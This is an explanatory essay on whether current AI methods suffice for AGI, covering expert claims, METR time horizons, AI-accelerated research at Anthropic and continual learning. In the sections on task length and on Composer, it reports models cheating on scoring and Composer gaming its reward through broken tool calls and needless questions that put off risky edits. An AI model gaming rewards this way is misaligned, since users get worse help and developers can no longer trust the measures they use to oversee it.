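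Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expects no new fundamental ideas before 2035. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview, he named three existing ideas that he thinks are enough to keep increasing intelligence: transformers (the network design behind today's language models), scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. He was more cautious than the interview's title, and left open whether the result would be AGI.

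Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a narrower version of the claim to Patel in May 2025. They thought existing algorithms could automate white-collar work within about five years, as long as companies collected the right data. Such automation would transform the economy without necessarily producing a system that could do everything a person can.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to the automation claim. In September 2026 he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). John Schulman is more reserved. When Patel asked him that month why superintelligence might still not exist in 2036, he answered that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weakest areas and poor judgment still hold research back. He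 also said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive.

All of these people except Patel work or have worked at AI companies. They have seen unpublished results, and many of them profit if investors believe the claims.

### Five premises

The case for sufficiency has five premises:

1. Pretraining makes a model succeed often enough for rewards to work.
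2. Rewards take the model beyond its demonstrations.
3. Developers can build rewarded tasks for most valuable work.
4. Skills from those tasks carry over to the rest.
5. Longer context or automated research closes the remaining gaps.

Of the five premises, the one about the role of pretraining has the best support. The weakest is that skills will carry over to work that nobody can simulate, followed by the premise that the remaining gaps will close. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and all were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. They aren't fully independent, though, because if skills carry over very well, for example, developers need fewer kinds of training task.

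The claim that AI systems could automate AI research requires less generalization. For it to hold, skills must carry over from short experiments to whole research projects, but not to politics or medicine. AI research also suits reinforcement learning better than most work does, because it consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and software can score many of the results.

### From occasional success to new results

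Experiments on small and large models show that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, which pretraining supplies. McGrew explains that pretraining alone isn't enough because people rarely write down their thoughts. The web therefore contains mostly finished answers, and a model has to discover for itself how to reason its way to one.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that the model never solves. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, learning these from a final reward takes an astronomical number of attempts. Developers can train the model on easier versions of a problem, give partial credit or do more mid-training. Better pretraining also helps. R&D World reports that Brockman told Kantrowitz a stronger base model learns faster from its own attempts because it "needs to make fewer mistakes". These remedies work for problems made up of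 steps that the model can almost do, but a problem that needs a wholly new idea may have no easier version to practise on.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that trained models can go beyond the demonstrations they learn from. FrontierMath is a set of math problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's revision dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, but errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 5 to nearly 98 percent.

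The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, so a proof of an open conjecture would be better evidence. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written in the formal language Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This account is second-hand, and mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

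The main objection to this premise is Yue and colleagues' finding that base models often catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when they get enough attempts. The finding matters less here than for explaining how reinforcement learning works. If training makes a model reliably produce proofs that no person has written, the model has gone beyond its demonstrations, whether the ability is new or was previously just very rare. A more serious limit is that few fields have checkers as good as those in mathematics.

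### Tasks for most valuable work

Dwarkesh Patel describes the laboratories' bet as training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments. A million tasks would cost $4.4 billion, which is not prohibitive. That figure assumes $2,000 per task, the upper end of the usual range reported by Epoch AI's interviewees, plus Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task for computing. Douglas and Bricken argue that white-collar work is valuable enough to justify collecting the data one job at a time.

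Some tasks, however, such as winning an election or building a company, can't be replayed no matter how much a lab spends. Even for ordinary office work, Brockman told Kantrowitz, OpenAI had moved past testing on benchmarks and now needed to see its models in real use and get feedback to develop them further. This suggests OpenAI doesn't expect artificial environments to cover everything.

Supporters usually reply that environments don't have to cover every task, because a model can learn general skills in them, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The premise about tasks therefore holds for a large share of computer work, and the rest of the argument depends on whether these skills transfer to tasks outside the environments.

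### Skill that carries over

McGrew says that intelligence generalises well once a model has it, so work on mathematics also improves legal reasoning, but he gives no figures. In published studies of smaller models, training on one subject had mixed effects on performance in others. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, however, show that a leading system can handle unfamiliar games.

The objection is that models may become excellent at whatever developers put into an environment and remain unreliable elsewhere. Beren Millidge told Patel that if progress disappoints, this is the most likely way, with a gap persisting between simulation and reality. He thinks this outcome is unlikely, because he already sees some generalisation from reinforcement learning in practice. Schulman agreed with the description and said he has noticed that people greet a new model as AGI, use it for a month or so,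 and then start to find it dumb. He can't predict how many more times this will happen.

Amodei told Patel that a model may get worse if its developers train it on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into it. As a demanding test of the whole premise, he suggests asking whether a model trained only in environments could give better advice on winning the 1948 Senate race in Texas than Lyndon Johnson, who won it. Nobody can run that test, and Patel calls the question open.

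The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the failure comes from the systems' design. He says he wrote in 1998 that such systems have trouble with things unlike those they were trained on, and that the problem keeps recurring. His examples in *R&D World*, from a talk in October 2025, include models that can't label the parts of an elephant. The talk predates the latest models, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen since. That rise weakens the claim that unfamiliar tasks defeat these systems in general, but it doesn't show that they are reliable in messy work.

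### The length of tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure progress on longer work. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

The horizon $h$ is the task length, measured in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time, and $s$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and the invented value $s = 1$, the model completes 4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and 64-hour tasks 20 percent of the time. The model may need far less time than a human to do these tasks.

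METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. In May it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) describes recent growth as about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If tenfold growth continued from 16 hours, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, within a year.

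The latest values are hard to interpret. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because few of them are that long, and it did not regard its June figures as robust either. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a model passes six of ten very long tasks, two of them by exploiting the scoring. Its success rate is 60 percent if the cheats count and 40 percent if they don't, so that choice can determine whether the horizon lies above or below the length of those tasks.

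The horizons may also be a poor measure of how models perform in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80 percent success also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks with a clear pass or fail, which leaves out the messier ones. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published enough detail. Still, his comparison is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of anyone's job.

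### Longer context

Critics object that even a model that handles long tasks stops learning when its training ends. Supporters answer, by Patel's account, that the model can learn from its context window instead. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, the model could keep the record of those six months in its prompt. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or a billion tokens at Patel's figure of a million tokens per hour of video. Written records would take far fewer tokens.

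Supporters also argue that inefficient training need not prevent AGI. By Patel's estimate, models need about a million times as much data as people do, but developers pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the important measure is how fast the model learns within a session, which has been improving. Whether learning within a session can replace lasting learning is a separate dispute.

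### Automated research

If longer context isn't enough to reach AGI, automated research might find a method that is. AI companies' own figures are striking, but they describe supervised work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development, based on ratings made by its own models. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced that the company had reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, as Help Net Security reported.

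John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the *Los Angeles Times* that for years developers have used each generation of models to write code for the next. He said earlier attempts to have models train and improve other models produced minor gains and no big creative leaps.

The first detailed outside check came on November 5. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, examined internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Growth in that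 score since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative. The headline number also varies with the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and only 1.4 when the models of all developers are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may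 have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

Anthropic's own statements have been cautious, and METR questions that caution. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly be above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted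 many of METR's conclusions about the speed of progress. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that progress could by default speed up further, even though AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### How much faster the researchers must be

For overall progress to double, the researchers themselves must get a much larger boost. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose compute used to supply half of the progress and still grows at its old rate. For the total to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. If compute supplied only a third, they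 must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same experiment compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is ten times as much.

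Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiment compute would not have stayed the same, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If both rise fourfold, progress is four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by this 55 percent gives AI a 44 percent share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because training the final model and running experiments are separate uses of chips.

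The most important question for the automation claim is whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. As a simplified example, suppose each gain of 1 percent speeds up research enough to produce a further 0.2 percent, which produces another 0.04 percent, and so on. These gains would add up to 1.25 percent. Progress would sustain itself only if each gain produced another at least as large, which in this example would take a loop five times as strong.

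Naam wrote this before METR published its assessment. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times and were not confident. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much less that this will produce a missing fundamental idea. The automation claim depends on such an idea if the current combination falls short.

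### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

Reinforcement learning grew while these gains were being made, but so did almost everything else. Brockman attributes improvements in the later training stages partly to better pretraining. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the *perplexity* of its base models had improved over time. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average next-token loss, so a drop in the loss from 2.0 to 1.8 nats lowers it from 7.4 to 6.0. Base models have had no reinforcement learning, so this improvement came from pretraining.

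ARC-AGI-3 showed that thinking time and the software around a model also matter. OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 come closer to a fair test because, according to SemiAnalysis, they share a base model, but OpenAI changed the data, tools and thinking time along with the rewards. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning at Anthropic. The public report, however, relies mainly on the combined index.

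*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on compute and can no longer expand cheaply. The slowdown may be milder if better pretraining and AI-assisted research produced much of the recent growth.

### What counts as AGI

Part of the disagreement about whether this combination is enough for AGI is about what counts as AGI. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" AGI reaches at least the 90th. The paper placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level.

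In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues instead ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

Industry leaders use looser standards. According to R&D World, Brockman put progress at "70 to 80%" of the way to a system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though he expects its abilities to remain uneven. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AGI already exists, but by AGI he meant an agent that creates a billion-dollar app that soon fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

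| Standard | What a system must do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Create one briefly valuable app | Met, according to Huang |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging | Match an unskilled person at many non-physical tasks | Met by 2023 |
| Brockman | Do almost any intellectual task on a computer | "70 to 80%" there |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
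| Morris and colleagues, Expert | Reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults at many non-physical tasks | Not met in 2023 |

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues matters most for the argument because it scores lasting memory separately. A model without lasting memory could score at most 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues think very long context hides this gap, whereas supporters of the sufficiency claim think it solves the problem. Brockman's standard concerns tasks, so a model that looks everything up in a very long context could meet it.

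### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This result bears only on the claim that current approaches are sufficient. A researcher who expects AI to automate its own research and find a new method could give the same answer and still expect AGI soon. The question also didn't specify whether more reinforcement learning counts as scaling up or as a new approach, and reasoning models were only about six months old when the report appeared.

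Two prominent researchers agree with the majority. Yann LeCun said before he left Meta that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which quotes both, finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

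The Forecasting Research Institute asked about dates instead of methods. Its standard was AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In June 2026 it reported that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. If the expert medians are treated as one person's views, they imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so the chance reaches 50 percent some time later. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

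METR's November findings moved some forecasters much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median had been about 2030, and he puts the chance of the 2027 date at somewhat below 50 percent. A superhuman AI researcher would satisfy the automation claim's main premise but not yet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the milestone each group chose. The rest depends on how quickly such a researcher could master all the other occupations, and there is still no direct evidence about that.

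## The objection that these systems do not learn from experience

People who change jobs learn most of the new one by doing it. A language model learns before release, and its weights then stay the same until the developer trains it again. Several prominent researchers think this is why scaling alone won't take the current approach to AGI. They want models capable of *continual learning*, meaning that they retain what they learn from new experience without losing earlier skills, but they disagree about how much of the current approach could be kept.

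### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, shares some of Richard Sutton's doubts about imitation. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argue that human data is running out, because most of the text that could improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will. Human data also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made, and a model trained to reason as people do inherits their mistakes. Such a model trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People corrected such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

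One proposal is to build agents that produce their own training data by acting in the world. Such an agent would have one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of many short conversations. Its reward would come from the consequences of its actions, such as whether people who ate a cake found it tasty, rather than from an expert's guess based on the recipe. If a user asked for help with fitness, a network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the weight given to each if the user was unhappy with the results.

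Both sides of the debate can find support in Silver and Sutton's essay. Its main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They also quote DeepSeek's work on R1 with approval and, in a footnote, count adaptation within the context window as learning. They believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is a strong enough foundation.

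Critics can point out that Silver and Sutton's essay calls for agents that learn from long streams of experience, whereas training with verifiable rewards mostly uses separate attempts that end in a reset. The essay notes that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and simulators this way but never progressed to open-ended problems. It is therefore good support for using more reinforcement learning, but not for the claim that resettable environments are enough.

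### Oak Lab and the big world

Sutton goes further and thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed announced a company called Oak Lab, as Nichols reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). They want to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He argues that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs, so it can't make real discoveries.

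The Indian Express reports that Oak Lab's algorithms are meant to learn "without storing or replaying data". This would rule out most of the current training process, since pretraining uses a stored copy of much of the web and GRPO compares stored attempts at the same task.

Sutton and Javed base their plan on the *big world hypothesis*, which they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. Suppose 2 percent of the online shop's customers ask for refunds while a model is in training, and the rate later rises to 6 percent. A fixed estimate stays at 2 percent. A learning agent can instead correct its estimate $v$ each week towards the rate $x$ that it observes:

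$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(x - v)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate reaches 4.6 percent after ten weeks. A model with fixed weights can also read the latest refund rate in its prompt. The hypothesis is more of a problem for such models when the change is hard to notice or describe, such as a slow shift in what customers find polite.

Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training wipes out earlier skills, is "totally curable". The cure would build on an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that they can learn again. Resetting units helps a network keep its ability to learn, but it is less clear how well it would protect what a large model already knows. Oak Lab is a few months old, and nobody has shown that an agent of this kind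 can do anything like the range of tasks that language models can.

The usual reply to Sutton is that imitation makes learning from rewards feasible. With Code World Model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a network with random weights would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{51}$ attempts. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. But Sutton wouldn't start with text. He compares learning agents to animals, which act and perceive at a fast, low level and learn all the time. Evolution gives animals a head start, and pretraining may give language models a similar one. If so, it makes sense to pretrain before reinforcement learning, and Sutton's strongest point is that learning shouldn't stop after these stages.

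### World models and poor generalisation

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the problem lies in what models learn to predict. According to Transformer, he wants systems to learn a *world model* by watching and acting. A world model is an internal model of how one event or action leads to another, and an agent could use it to test a plan before acting.

His proposed design is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, which is nearly impossible and mostly useless. JEPA instead predicts an embedding of what comes next. In a simple form, the loss is

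$$L = \lVert g(e(x)) - e(y) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is what the system has seen, $y$ is what follows, $e$ turns each into an embedding, and $g$ predicts the second embedding from the first. The embedding can leave out the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. (Training also needs some way to stop $e$ from giving everything the same embedding, which would make the loss zero.)

A robot running one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to abstract plans, such as launching a product in a new market. So far, planning with world models works mainly for fairly short, specific tasks.

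World models don't automatically cope with change either. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tested whether these models can reuse what they have learned when the physical context changes but the agent needs no new knowledge. Even this was difficult if the model's internal representation was sensitive to the change. Robots that could apply old knowledge in new surroundings would be better evidence for LeCun's approach than accurate video prediction.

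Ilya Sutskever says the problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He calls for a new age of research but, unlike LeCun, doesn't single out one design. Driving illustrates the size of the gap. Florida requires 50 supervised hours before a teenager can get a licence, about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. This comparison overstates the gap, because teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, and Waymo may not have needed all those miles. But people would still be far ahead even after a large correction.

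### Why rehearse every skill?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, bases the objection on ordinary jobs. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. It isn't worth building a training set for each laboratory and task, whereas a new colleague can learn from a few corrections.

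His argument then goes as follows:

1. Most jobs need many small skills that depend on the company, the day and the people involved.
2. People pick these up from little experience, much of which nobody can repeat.
3. Models can't yet do this reliably, and their weights don't change on the job.
4. Developers therefore pay to rehearse skills such as using a browser or building a spreadsheet before release.
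5. A humanlike learner would not need this rehearsal.

Either models will soon learn on the job, which would make the rehearsal pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't close. Patel infers from the spending on rehearsal that AI companies don't really expect models to learn this way soon.

The spending is weak evidence for this. A company that expected humanlike learners in three years would still want to sell a model that can use spreadsheets now. Rehearsing common skills is also cheap per user, because many users share the cost. At the $4,400 per task estimated earlier for buying and running environments, 500 tasks would cost $2.2 million, or $2.20 per user if a million people need the skill. If only one laboratory needs it, there is nobody to share the cost with. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in common skills like using a browser, and his argument is much stronger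 for skills that few users share.

Another reply is that automated research could solve this problem. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to learn from experience, a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

In his June 2026 essay on Dwarkesh, Patel adds that AI companies are wasting their best data. He estimates that they use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and says almost none of that work improves the models. Yet he argues that only real use shows what customers want and what mistakes the models make in their organisations. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

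Patel doesn't think the problem is permanent. In December 2025 he expected a first version of continual learning within a year, human-level continual learning after another 5 to 10 years, and AGI within a decade or two.

### Experience in the prompt

The supporters' main answer to Patel is that a model can learn from experience held in a long context window. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can do this within a game.

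Memory is an obstacle to doing the same for months. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, a language model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token at every layer, called the *KV cache*. Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes per number. Each token takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the cache becomes larger than the model at about 427,000 tokens. Six months of work recorded on video, roughly a billion tokens, would need a cache of 328 terabytes for each user. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) conclude from this linear growth, in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, that systems have to move information from the context into the weights. But newer designs store much less per token, and few workers need a perfect record of their last six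 months.

A model can also keep notes. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested a system that condenses feedback from each task into short written lessons and retrieves them for similar tasks. The feedback can be as simple as whether the result was correct. Lessons collected by one model also helped another. This is an advantage over weight updates, because a company can keep its notes when it switches models.

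Notes can go out of date, though. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), agents had to work out how a business system behaved across four successive versions. Some agents kept revising one description, while others started again for each version. With Google's Gemma 4 as the underlying model, revising scored 94 out of 100 on the third version, compared with 71 for starting again. On the fourth version, revising scored 80 and starting again scored 90, because the revising agent still relied on a rule that no longer applied. Averaged across the three later versions, revising scored higher with all three underlying models, by 3.5 to 9.7 points.

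Some skills are also hard to write down. Transformer recounts that researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of rules, which left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. Notes about macrophages might have the same gap. A long context could also hold example slides, which might help, but the model would have to learn from them every time.

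### Composer's five-hour updates

Some developers already update their models' weights using data from real use. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described "real-time RL" for its coding model, Composer, in March 2026. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. A new version can come out every five hours. Charlie O'Neill explained to Patel in September that Cursor releases the new version if it does better on internal tests and discards it otherwise.

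Cursor uses real customers because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions. The gains so far are modest. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, users kept Composer's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to exploit the reward by making broken tool calls to avoid a penalty and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Rewards from real consequences, which Silver and Sutton recommend, can evidently be hacked too.

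Composer fits Patel's prediction of a first version within a year, but it learns from a vast number of sessions, and all users get the same update. The biologist needs a model that learns from a handful of corrections in one laboratory.

According to 张's report of the conversation, O'Neill said that when developers try this with either SFT or on-policy distillation, the model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge. A pass-or-fail reward also carries very little information. Beren Millidge added that a model that trains indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why companies keep training new base models. The three guests expected the time between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour,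 at which point continual learning would really be solved.

### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C, and trained the model on twenty of them in sequence. For each fact, they trained a new low-rank adapter and merged it into the weights before training on the next fact. The test questions required the model to use a fact as well as repeat it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

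After training on one statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, the model ended up answering 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. Training on 24 varied examples per fact raised this to 46 percent. Distillation on the same varied prompts gave 13 percent when the model trained on its teacher's answers, and 27 or 31 percent when it trained on its own.

The researchers then taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, to find out which part of the training mattered. The table shows how often the model could still use the first fact:

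| Training on the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended on the later training, and how it had learned the fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a lesson just by teaching it well. The model still retained traces of the forgotten facts. Among facts on which it failed every question after repeated-statement training, the statement's log-probability kept a median of 69 percent of its original increase, so better training might recover some of these facts.

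Putting a fact in the prompt worked far better than any of these methods. The untrained model then answered 91 percent of questions correctly, although the marking was more lenient. For now, this result favours keeping new facts in the context when there is room.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) used larger batches and also found heavy forgetting. After learning four sets of 500 facts in sequence, a model kept 31 percent of its recall of the first set. The method also runs out of room for new learning, because it keeps the released file the same by confining changes to a narrow range around each weight. Each update left room for about 82.5 percent as much new learning as the one before, so after twelve updates about 10 percent ($0.825^{12}$) of the total capacity remained.

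These results may overstate how much the largest models forget. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that earlier research overestimated forgetting by studying small networks, and that learning new tasks interferes less with old ones in larger models. It points out that developers already train language models on very different kinds of data in sequence, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. But *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study in which larger language models forgot more. Training in a few long stages is also a different problem from making thousands of small updates, which published experiments have mostly tested on small models.

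Developers may combine the methods. Millidge suggested to Patel that many copies of a model could learn separate jobs and then pool their lessons in occasional joint training. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a similar day-and-night cycle for a small model on a user's device, based on a theory that brains learn quickly during experience and consolidate the results later.

### Observations that would favour each side

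Researchers could test this directly by placing three learners in the biologist's laboratory for six months: a newly hired person, a frozen model with a long context and notes, and a model whose weights change. They would count the corrections each learner needed to reach the same error rate, and check whether each could still do its earlier tasks. If the frozen model kept up with the person, continual learning in the weights would hardly matter for this kind of work. If the frozen model stopped improving while the updated model continued, that would support Patel and O'Neill. If both models needed thousands of corrections where the person needed ten, Sutskever's diagnosis would look right, since better storage wouldn't fix the problem.

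Sutton's case would be much stronger if an agent that had never trained on human text learned a broad range of useful skills from one continuous stream of experience. LeCun's case would be stronger if robots with JEPA-style world models needed far fewer demonstrations in unfamiliar homes than robots built on vision-language models, given the same training data.

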